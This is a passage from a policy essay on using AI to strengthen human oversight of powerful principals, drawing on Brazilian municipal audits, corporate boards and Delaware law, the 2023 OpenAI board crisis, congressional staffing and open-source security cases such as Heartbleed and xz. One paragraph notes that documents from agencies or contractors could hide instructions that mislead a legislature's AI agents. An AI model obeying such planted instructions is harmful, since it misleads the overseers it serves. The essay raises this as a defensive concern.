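A mayor might steal less after an audit because he fears the voters or because he fears the courts. Avis and colleagues separated the two with a model in which a mayor weighs what he gains from corruption against what it may cost him. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so in the second term he no longer has to worry about re-election. The effort he puts into corruption is then

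e = (1 − b₀p) / (2b₁p)

where p is how strongly corruption raises the risk of legal action, b₀ is the fixed part of the penalty, and b₁ is how quickly the penalty grows with the offence. An audit increases p because it gives prosecutors evidence. If b₀ and b₁ are both 1, raising p from 0.2 to 0.25 reduces e from 2 to 1.5. A first-term mayor faces the same legal risk and may also lose votes, so a comparison of mayors in their first and second terms helps to show how much each risk matters.

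When the economists fitted the model to the Brazilian data, legal consequences for mayors explained 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, and it could include the effect of damage to a mayor's reputation outside elections. But court and police records also suggest that legal consequences mattered. An earlier audit made a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor about 20 per cent more likely. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with their own judicial district, where it was 35 per cent.

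An experiment by the CGU, which Avis and colleagues also describe, suggests that the threat of an audit can by itself reduce waste and corruption. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of their purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. Mayors normally faced much lower odds of an audit, between 9 and 26 per cent over a whole term, depending on the state. Automated tools could examine every municipality's purchases every day, but this would deter mayors only if they believed that an alert might bring auditors or the police.

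### Civic and state auditors compared

The CGU and the TCU can search protected databases as well as public data, whereas civic groups rely mainly on what the government publishes. But Brazilian agencies often keep the rules behind their tools secret, while outsiders can inspect Rosie's code. When a researcher asked Rio de Janeiro's state audit court about a program that uses street images to estimate whether a bidder is a ghost company, the court refused to give even general information about its data.

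The difference in powers is larger still. Serenata could ask questions, but a deputy or the Chamber could ignore them, and open data could not give its volunteers the power to search a home or seize money. Federal police investigating the alleged embezzlement of House funds searched a deputy's flat and reported seizing about R$400,000 in cash, according to The Brazilian Report's *Members of Congress face back-to-back raids*.

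Civic groups have more freedom to choose their targets. Serenata pursued claims too small for the authorities to investigate, and no official could order it to stop. This freedom came with insecurity, because Serenata depended on donors and on a social media company's rules. Some founders kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes in case someone threatened them.

The two kinds of auditor can also work together. The TCU (2026) reports that in 2025 it began recruiting volunteers, with the civic group Observatório Social do Brasil, to inspect about 3,700 stalled building projects for schools and other education facilities. Volunteers can visit far more sites than the court's staff could, and the court can act on what they find, whereas Serenata never had a partner that could do so. The court also let citizens choose five subjects for audits and completed those audits the same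 year.

The CGU is part of the president's administration, but it has operational autonomy, and research that Avis and colleagues cite ranks it among the least politicised federal agencies. For a mayor, it is an outside overseer backed by the federal government. The evidence from the lottery therefore comes from a powerful central government checking much weaker local ones. It gives good reason to expect that audits could restrain a mayor or an agency head who commands AI. The evidence is weaker for a president who commands AI, because the auditors, the police and the AI agents may all answer to the president.

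## Equipping company directors

Unlike Brazil's volunteer auditors, a company's board can dismiss the person it oversees, the chief executive. But it usually lacks information. Outside directors often have full-time jobs elsewhere and meet only a few times a year. Managers shape the agenda, write the board papers and control which staff the directors meet. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, note that directors may rely on what management tells them unless they see warning signs, and that many boards have known far too little about the risks their managers were taking.

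### Why a tougher board may hear less

One remedy is to appoint more independent directors, but this can backfire in the model presented in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005).

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board.
3. The board gathers its own information and decides how closely to monitor him. Independent directors monitor more, because their careers do not depend on him.
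4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers. Otherwise he chooses, with the board's advice.

A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. If the board is too independent, he keeps quiet. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that monitors him less but learns more from him. Another solution is to have separate boards for advice and monitoring, as in some European countries.

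There is good evidence that outside directors need information to be useful. From 2002, new American rules forced many companies to add outside directors, whether or not the companies were doing well. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, and worsened where information was hard to get. They treated information as hard to get if few stock analysts followed a company, or if the analysts' forecasts were inaccurate or differed widely. In their 2007 draft, whose figures may differ from the published ones, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of outsiders was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. An AI tool that made information easier to get might therefore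 make outside directors more valuable, but the study compared companies, not directors with and without such tools.

### When the chief executive has an AI adviser

A chief executive can now take a problem to an AI system instead of the board, privately and at almost no cost. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model what happens next. Asking the board for help suggests that she may not be up to the job, so she asks only if

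(a − k) × w ≥ p × J

where a is the chance that the board solves the problem, k is the chance that AI solves it, w is her bonus for a solution, p is the chance that the board dismisses her for asking, and J is what keeping the job is worth to her.

Suppose the board can solve 80 per cent of such problems, and the chief executive's bonus is worth 1 to her and her job 4. Without AI, she will ask the board for advice as long as the risk of dismissal is no more than 20 per cent. If AI could solve 30 per cent of the problems for her, she would accept a risk of only 12.5 per cent, and shareholders who wanted her to keep asking would need a board less likely to dismiss her. If directors also used AI and solved 90 per cent, the limit would rise to 15 per cent. In the full model her bonus falls too, which lowers the limit further. Ferreira and Li conclude that AI makes boards monitor less unless it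 improves the directors' advice much more than it helps the chief executive.

Ferreira and Li also find that helping the board discover problems by itself changes nothing, because shareholders have already set terms that make the chief executive disclose them. This is a weak argument against equipping directors to look for misconduct, because the secret in the model is a business problem she can't solve, not an order she wants to hide. Ferreira and Li acknowledge that it would be easier to get her to disclose problems if her contract penalised withholding them and the board could prove she had done so. They rule this out because such problems are too complex to specify in advance. But a contract could cover simpler matters, such as a failed safety test, and a company's AI logs might show when she learned of it. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on real boards.

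### What the tools do and who uses them

An AI tool can read a whole board pack, compare it with earlier ones and draft questions. Suppose a chief executive uses AI agents to write the company's software, and reports in March that engineers review all of it, but in June that they review "all critical" software. A tool could point out the new wording, and a director could ask what the engineers no longer review. If the tool could also query internal data, it could count the software changes that nobody had checked. Managers can also use AI to find the weak points in a presentation before the directors do.

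Directors have adopted AI faster than companies have made rules for it. In a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, reported in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. But when Deloitte surveyed company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff for *Board use of AI* (2026), 71 per cent of those at public companies did not know whether their boards had used AI for meetings. Almost half said their company did not expressly support its use. The surveys cover different companies, but together they suggest many directors use AI without telling the company.

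Most of this use is probably fairly simple. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a survey by the university NHH, 40 per cent of respondents used AI to read board papers in advance or summarise them, and 22 per cent used it to analyse data. The 777 respondents volunteered and were unusually keen on AI, so the true figures are probably lower.

Diligent, which makes software for boards, advertises an "AI Board Member" that lets directors enter a meeting "knowing nothing was missed". No tool that reads only the board pack can guarantee this, because managers may have left something out. Vendors also promise to save directors time, but Larcker and colleagues report that directors who receive much more information spend longer preparing.

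The most relevant independent evidence is an experiment by INSEAD and the Wharton School, in which six boards of human executives and one of AI agents discussed the same business case. INSEAD's *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that evaluators rated the AI board much higher on decisions and use of evidence, while the human boards lost focus and overlooked data. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) adds that the AI board was weaker on the informal and interpersonal side of governance. One AI board is a tiny sample, and some of the evaluators were AI systems. The result supports using AI to read board papers closely. However, all the boards worked from the same papers, and the experiment did not test whether AI could catch a chief executive who had left something out of them.

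### What the tool can see

The most important design choice is therefore whether the tool sees only what management supplies.

| What the tool can search | What it could find | How managers could still hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers | Contradictions and forgotten promises | Leave the subject out, or write the papers to suit the software |
| Company data that managers select | Differences between the papers and the underlying records | Exclude a folder |
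| All company records, under the board's control | Instructions that never reached the board | Avoid making a record |

Larcker and colleagues consider a tool with access to all of a company's data. They warn that boards may not want this for legal reasons, and that directors who can examine everything may start to act as managers. A reasonable compromise is to give the board permanent access to the records most likely to reveal serious trouble, such as senior executives' instructions to AI agents, safety incidents and staff complaints. An auditor who reports to the board could run the searches without managers seeing them.

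### What Delaware law requires and allows

Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, its courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and to respond to the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Such claims rarely succeed, because the shareholder must show bad faith. Still, if AI agents do a company's most important work, a board that receives no reports on them is taking a legal risk.

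Directors have strong rights to see records. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role, and a company that objects must prove the purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes this access as "virtually unfettered".

Shareholders have much weaker rights, which Delaware narrowed further in March 2025. Before then, the law did not define "books and records". Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records?* (2025) explains that courts generally took the phrase to mean the company's founding documents, board minutes and related papers, but sometimes included other records. The law now has a fixed list, which includes board minutes and the material directors received for their decisions. To get anything else, a shareholder usually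 has to show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific record is essential. This makes it harder to gather evidence for a *Caremark* claim.

The statute does not mention executives' instructions to AI, so access depends on its general wording. A director has a good argument that prompts and agent logs are "other corporate records", since the Code allows companies to keep records in any electronic form, including records that someone else administers for them. The argument is weaker for a chat on an executive's personal account, which raises the same problems as officials' private chats. Shareholders would generally have no right to a prompt unless it had gone to the board. Before 2025 they could argue for access to communications among officers or employees that never reached the directors, which Mondaq's *An Updated Primer on Delaware Books and Records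 Demands* calls "Officer-Level Materials". Shareholders who have sued can still seek prompts through the courts.

### Liability, confidentiality and summaries

Directors also have a legal reason to avoid monitoring too closely. They must inquire when they see a warning sign, and Larcker and colleagues expect AI monitoring to produce a great many. A director who ignores 200 alerts may be in a worse legal position than one who never received them. Boards could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which alerts someone must investigate and recording why they closed the others.

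Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. But the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* refers to experts as persons and does not mention software, so a director who relied only on a chatbot's summary might not have this protection. The same law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot serve on the board, though it can advise the directors.

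Board packs contain takeover plans, legal advice and other secrets. In the survey of American directors, 49 per cent had heard of board members using public AI tools instead of company-approved ones. OnBoard (2026), another vendor, warns that consumer accounts may use uploaded papers for training unless the user turns this off. A tool that records meetings also creates evidence that investors could use in a lawsuit. An approved tool with a clear retention policy would remove much of this risk.

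Summaries can make each director better informed but the board as a whole less so. Suppose that five directors each notice half of the important points in a board pack. If they read it independently, all five will miss only about 3 per cent of the points (0.5 to the fifth power). If they all read one summary that leaves out 10 per cent of the points, all five will miss those. Real directors tend to notice the same things, so the difference would be smaller, but the risk is still a good reason for each of them to read a different part of the pack in full.

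Directors who use AI may also become too confident. Ferreira and Li cite experiments in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped admitting that they did not know. They answered more questions but were right less often. Only 8 per cent of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expected directors to check AI output for accuracy or have a person review it.

### OpenAI, November 2023

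In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within five days. Much of what is publicly known about the directors' reasons comes from testimony in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial.

The directors had often been badly informed. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Information from insiders led to the dismissal. By Toner's account, it began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, told her of serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever had been considering them for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat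 With Musk*). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied fostering a culture of lying (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but they concerned OpenAI's pursuit of profit, not whether the board was right to remove Altman.

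A tool limited to board papers would not have revealed a launch that management had left out of them. A tool that could search product plans probably would have, and a search of executives' messages might have found contradictory statements earlier. But no tool can search unrecorded conversations. The board depended on senior colleagues willing to come forward. Faithful AI agents in their place would not have approached a director unless told to.

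The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees about an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Without them, the company would have lost most of its value. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

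Better evidence might have helped the directors keep the staff on their side. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, which gave employees little reason to doubt his version. But many employees had reasons to support him whatever the evidence, including the value of their shares, so information alone probably would not have saved the decision to fire him.

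If AI agents had done most of OpenAI's work, the employees' threat would have mattered less. The outcome might then have depended on whether the agents still obeyed Altman after the vote. A company can settle this in advance by giving someone who answers to the board the power to cut off a dismissed chief executive's access.

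## Equipping legislatures and their staff

OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive by a simple vote, and a parliament can bring down a prime minister in much the same way. But the US Congress can remove a president only if two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. Legislatures therefore rely mostly on smaller powers to check the executive, such as questioning ministers, demanding documents, holding hearings and refusing funding.

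To use those powers well, a legislature needs staff with time to investigate, experts who can interpret what the staff find, and data that the executive has not selected. It also needs the legal power to demand answers, such as by subpoena (an order to testify or hand over records), and members who want to use that power. AI tools can partly make up for a shortage of staff and expertise, but not for missing powers or members who don't want to use them.

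Many parliaments get much of their information from the governments they oversee. COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees on EU affairs, surveyed the EU's national parliaments and the European Parliament and received 36 responses. Thirty-one respondents used input from their government to judge whether the EU should leave a matter to its member states. For complex proposals, 29 asked the government for explanatory material, while 21 consulted outside experts. A parliament and its government are often on the same side in EU negotiations, so this reliance is less worrying than it would be in an inquiry into the government's conduct.

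### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of overseeing an executive in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a "police patrol", the legislature inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. With "fire alarms", it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because critics were looking for police patrols. Its members preferred fire alarms, since other people do the searching and the members get credit for helping whoever complained.

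AI widens patrols by letting the same staff review more decisions. Suppose a ministry's agents make 20,000 decisions a month and a committee's staff can read a random 200. If an improper instruction affected 50 decisions, the sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If AI lets the staff review 2,000 decisions, the chance rises above 99 per cent. But if the instruction affected only one decision, the chance rises only from 1 to 10 per cent. Wider patrols are therefore much better at catching an instruction that affects many decisions than one that affects a single decision, and even then someone has to recognise that the sampled decision is improper.

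AI makes fire-alarm oversight easier for both citizens and staff. It can help a citizen write a complaint, and it can help staff group thousands of complaints and notice that letters to 40 different members describe the same refusal. Wilson describes a small trial of this method in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff. After thousands of civil servants left the US government in early 2025, the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation and four partners collected dozens of their accounts. An AI tool sorted the accounts into themes, and readers can open the quotations behind each theme. Staff could have read dozens of accounts without AI, so a collection of thousands would be a harder test.

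The public can also raise an effective alarm without AI. In early 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy, then withdrew it after members of the public commented. Some had pointed out that AI had written parts of the draft, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026).

Fire alarms work less well against a principal who uses faithful AI, because they depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. An applicant may never learn that she was refused because of an improper instruction, and a ministry with few human staff has few insiders who could tell a committee. As executives replace people with AI agents, legislatures will need to rely more on patrols, which is another reason to make governments log their use of AI.

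### Fewer people to do the checking

Congress has lost much of the staff it would need for patrols. The Brookings Institution's *Vital Statistics on Congress* shows that House committees employed about 2,000 people in 1979 and about 1,200 in 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, shrank from about 5,300 employees to 3,000 over the same period, although it has since regained some staff. Federal spending, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled in those years.

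Congress also closed its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, under the Republican majority led by Newt Gingrich. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recounts that the office began work in 1974 and studied subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. Moran argues that it gave lawmakers a source of information besides the industry, and wants Congress to rebuild it.

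The office could also contradict a president. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Carter judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked for the paper to be withdrawn, but the office refused. A legislature would need the same kind of independence to judge whether a ministry's AI agents work as the minister says.

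The GAO has taken over some of this work. When chatbots arrived, the Committee on House Administration borrowed a specialist from the GAO's science and technology team. FedScoop notes that such loans were once common but have become rare.

The GAO claimed $67.5 billion in financial benefits for the 2024 financial year, or $76 for every dollar it spent. It counts a benefit when Congress or an agency acts on its work, and some of those savings might have happened anyway. The $76 is also an average, so an additional dollar might return much less, especially if auditors already pursue the largest savings first. And it mostly measures money saved, which is a poor guide to whether audits restrain a president who abuses his powers.

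### Does capacity restrain presidents?

Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower addressed this question more directly in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016). They studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013, which presidents could issue without a vote in Congress. Until the mid-1940s, when Congress had few resources, presidents issued more orders when their opponents controlled it. After Congress gave its committees permanent professional staff, presidents issued fewer orders when facing an opposing Congress.

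The reversal is consistent with the idea that a capable Congress can punish a president for acting alone. But the main increase in capacity coincided with the end of a world war and the growth of the modern federal government, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from better staffing. The number of orders also does not measure how harmful they were. A president might issue fewer orders and use other instruments, such as memoranda, instead.

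Congressional investigations can restrain a president without any new law. In *Investigating the President*, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler (2014) compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings with over 50 years of opinion polls. Twenty more days of hearings in a month were associated with a drop of about 2.5 percentage points in the president's approval. Because a scandal could cause both the hearings and the drop, they also ran a survey experiment, in which people reacted more strongly to a charge of misconduct when told that a congressional committee had made it. But the polls end in 2006, and American voters have since become more loyal to their parties, so hearings may now have less effect on public opinion.

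If committees' charges carry this extra weight, giving their staff a tool that helps them prepare hearings may do more to restrain a president than giving the same tool to a private citizen. But software would not replace everything that professional staff gave Congress. An experienced committee aide knows whom to call in an agency and remembers what its last three directors promised.

### What parliaments use AI for

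The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, reports in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) that, according to preliminary data, 88 per cent of parliaments now use AI. This figure does not distinguish a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe speeches from one that uses it to audit contracts.

In COSAC's survey, which closed in February 2026, 18 of the 36 parliaments and chambers that answered used AI to draft or summarise documents, 16 used it for research and 14 for translation. Only five used it to analyse legislative proposals: both Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates and Malta's parliament. None of the main categories concerned how ministries spend money or carry out the law. COSAC deals with EU affairs, so its survey may have missed some of this work, but the results suggest that parliaments have mostly adopted AI for office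 tasks.

Of the 33 respondents who answered a question about risks, 26 were concerned about accuracy and 16 mentioned money. The officials at the IPU's meeting considered lack of capacity a bigger obstacle than lack of funding. They also reported that many members and staff use personal or unapproved tools, which may mean the approved ones do not meet their needs.

Poor data is another obstacle. Over 70 per cent of parliaments published legislative information online in 2024, but fewer than half had data systems compatible enough for advanced analysis (De Vrieze, *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*). De Vrieze also warns that executives often adopt AI first, adding to their existing advantage over legislatures.

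Besides changing its software, Ireland created a parliamentary committee in November 2024 to examine the use of AI in all departments. Most parliamentary committees follow only one department, so they might miss that two departments had bought the same flawed system, which the new committee could notice. The committee published its first interim report in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether it has changed what departments do.

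### Rules and mistakes in Congress

In summer 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose garbled first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer without editing it. Luna replied that most staff use AI. The mistake in the summary did no harm, but apparently nobody had read even the first line before filing it.

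*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes House guidance that forbids staff to enter constituents' information into a chatbot, create deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or let it finalise legislation. Aides who break the rules could in theory lose their jobs, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone either chamber had disciplined. Most of the staff they interviewed did not know the rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin has gone further than most by holding unannounced checks in her office.

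Two of the restrictions could hinder oversight. The first is that staff must remove personal details from constituents' complaints before putting them into a chatbot, and these complaints are the most common way outsiders alert a legislature to problems. According to FedScoop, the House is funding a system to track constituents' cases, which might reveal patterns more safely. The second is that Microsoft Copilot, for which the House bought 6,000 licences, refuses to criticise politicians or parties. This stops staff from using public money to write attacks, but Copilot might also refuse an aide who asks for a list of a cabinet secretary's false statements.

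The House and Senate allow different AI tools. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House has conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. The Senate approved the first three for use with official data in March 2026, but *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) reports that it had not approved Claude by June. The Senate's version of Copilot works only with what a user gives it and cannot search shared folders or email, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. This restriction protects confidential files but makes the tool poorly suited to searching 100,000 pages from an agency. The Senate's AI policy is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether its limits are sensible.

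Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told a House subcommittee that reviews of new tools often take more than a year (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). She asked for $500,000 to speed them up and $1 million for an office to train staff. In her experience, staff feel behind and unsure of what they may do. Offices that ask for training are probably less confident than most, but the Post's interviews support her account. *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (Committee on House Administration, 2026) describes a secure environment the House has since opened, where staff can build their own tools with expert help. Their early projects manage schedules, summarise bills and follow events on the House floor.

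The acting Librarian of Congress told the subcommittee that Congress's research service could not risk a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson criticises this standard too, replying that no AI system can meet it and that thousands of bills still have no summary. Both have a point, because an error in a published summary would damage the service's reputation, while an error in an analyst's reading list would waste only a few minutes of her time.

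Executive branches have moved faster than legislatures in adopting AI agents. Wilson reported in her newsletter that, as of spring 2026, no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use, although the IPU describes some trials. Defense Department staff had built more than 103,000 agents in about five weeks. Most presumably did simple tasks, and their number is little evidence of their value. Agents would bring new risks to a legislature, since a document from an agency or contractor could contain hidden instructions that mislead the agent reading it. But a committee will find it harder to ask good questions about a department that runs thousands of agents if its own staff have never used them.

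### Tracing a department's AI contracts

Suppose a cabinet secretary testifies that her department will spend about $12 million on AI this year, and that a person makes every decision on residence applications. To check both claims, a committee aide gives an AI tool the department's budget request, its published contract notices and the secretary's past testimony, and asks for a list of every AI contract, with the source passage for each figure.

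The tool lists 14 notices worth $46 million, nearly four times what the secretary said. The aide opens the notices to check the total, since it would be careless to publicize it first. Three are amendments that repeat the value of contracts already on the list. Without them, there are 11 contracts worth $37 million. These values are ceilings, the most the department may spend over several years. The department has committed only $13 million for this year, so the secretary appears to have been honest.

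The tool may also have missed contracts whose notices do not mention AI. To test this, a colleague who has not seen the list searches for the names of known suppliers. He finds eight AI contracts, six of which are on the tool's list. The tool found three-quarters of his contracts, so it probably found about three-quarters of all of them, which implies a total of about 15 (11 ÷ 0.75). The two searches together found 13, so perhaps two are still missing. The true number may be higher, because both searches are likely to miss a vaguely worded notice.

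The colleague's two new contracts add $6 million, for a total of $19 million. The larger is an order under a general cloud-computing contract, and the order's description of the work includes agents that issue routine refusals to applicants. This seems to contradict the secretary's testimony and matters more than the money.

The aide now reads the full transcript to check the secretary's exact words, and compares its date with the order's. She asks the department in writing whether a person reads each refusal before it goes out, and requests the agents' instructions. The department may have an innocent explanation, such as having cancelled this part of the work. If not, the committee can ask the secretary a precise question at its next hearing.

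### Partisanship and the elections of November 2026

Sceptics can object that partisanship keeps Congress from checking presidents, however many staff or tools it has. Members of the president's party have little wish to embarrass him, and the minority party cannot issue subpoenas or set a committee's agenda. In one month of autumn 2018, Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, called for subpoenas in seven investigations of the Trump administration, according to The Washington Times (2018). He could not issue them until his party took control of the House in January 2019, and better technology would not have changed that.

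*Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Robert Garcia, who is in line to lead the Oversight Committee, could then subpoena the records of Trump's conversations with Grok, a power no AI tool could have given him.

Capacity still matters despite this objection. Bolton and Thrower found that an opposing Congress restrained presidents only when it also had the resources to do so. Just Security's *The Anti-Stonewalling Playbook* points out that the new majority is sure of only two years. A committee that has already used AI to search public contracts and testimony can demand specific documents in its first week, instead of taking months to work out what to ask for.

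The elections did not give Congress a reliable way to enforce its demands. It can hold someone in contempt for defying a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) warns that Trump's department may be less likely to act for a Democratic chair. Congress can also sue, but a lawsuit may take longer than the two years each Congress lasts. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

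The Jerusalem Post reports that some Democrats plan to direct their demands at private companies and financiers linked to Trump, partly because they expect the White House to resist. The same approach could help a committee get records of the prompts given to an AI, because an AI company that has kept the conversations has less legal protection than a president.

In most parliamentary systems the government controls the majority, so the members most willing to investigate usually lack the votes to do so. Search tools for public records are especially valuable to these members, who can use them without a subpoena. A legislature can also give the opposition stronger powers. Germany's constitution, for example, lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

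## Opening scrutiny to journalists and volunteers: lessons from open-source software

Reporters and volunteers can search public records without a subpoena, just as opposition lawmakers can, and there are far more of them. Open-source software is a long-running test of how much it helps to have more people checking. Its developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, so anyone can read it and propose changes.

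The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for this openness in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay inspired by the operating system Linux. He named Linus's Law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His more careful version is that with enough testers and developers, people will quickly diagnose almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

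The law holds only if five other things are true:

- The material is public.
- People actually look at it.
- They are competent to recognise a fault.
- Others can test what they find.
- Someone will fix the fault.

The law is most plausible for bugs that users run into, such as crashes, because users notice them and complain. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years in a program that seems to work perfectly, until somebody looks for it. Fire-alarm oversight of governments has the same weakness, because people cannot complain about a harm they have not noticed.

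### Heartbleed and xz

OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 its developers accepted a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL did not verify that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word along with whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

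This flaw, later named Heartbleed, was in released versions from March 2012 until April 2014. By then, a Google engineer and a Finnish security company had each found it. About half a million websites were vulnerable. The code had been public the whole time, and a member of the OpenSSL team had reviewed the change before accepting it. But the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and companies that depended on it had apparently assumed that someone else was checking. Once people knew about the flaw, they could easily demonstrate it and fix it with a few lines of code, so the mistaken premise was that enough people would look.

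The xz case was a deliberate attack on a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer maintained xz. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that would have let the attacker run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the new version had reached most servers.

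Openness helped Freund because he could trace the delay into code his employer did not own. But he was not reviewing xz when he noticed the delay, and nobody can count on that kind of luck. Reading the public repository, the easiest place to inspect the code, would not have revealed the whole back door either, because Jia Tan had put one essential piece only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download.

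### Numbers and experience

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's Law on the core of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 by comparing its known vulnerabilities with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files changed by fewer.

This does not refute Raymond, because people who change code add faults as well as finding them, and complicated files probably need more developers in the first place. But *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) later looked directly at reviewers in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers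 had worked on fixing vulnerabilities before.

Both studies are correlational, and developers may assign more reviewers to risky files. Still, the studies give some reason to think that a few people who know what misconduct looks like, such as retired auditors, would help an investigation more than a large crowd of curious citizens.

### Cheap attention from AI

AI can supply some of the attention that OpenSSL lacked. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving OpenAI's o3 model a section of the Linux kernel containing a flaw he knew about. In 100 runs, the model found the flaw 8 times and raised 28 false alarms. When he gave it much more code at once, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but it also found a serious one that nobody had reported.

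Repetition makes even a weak reviewer useful. If each run has a chance p of finding a flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has an 8 per cent chance of finding the flaw, 30 runs find it about 92 per cent of the time, but also raise about eight false alarms. If the chance is 1 per cent, 30 runs find it only 26 per cent of the time. If the model cannot detect a kind of flaw, no number of runs will help. A thousand copies of one model are therefore much less valuable than a thousand reviewers with different backgrounds.

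AI reviewers have improved much since then. At a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, all found by the security company AISLE using an AI system. In *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026), another security company, Calif, lists a 37-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD among its recent work.

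### The PHP flaws of October 2026

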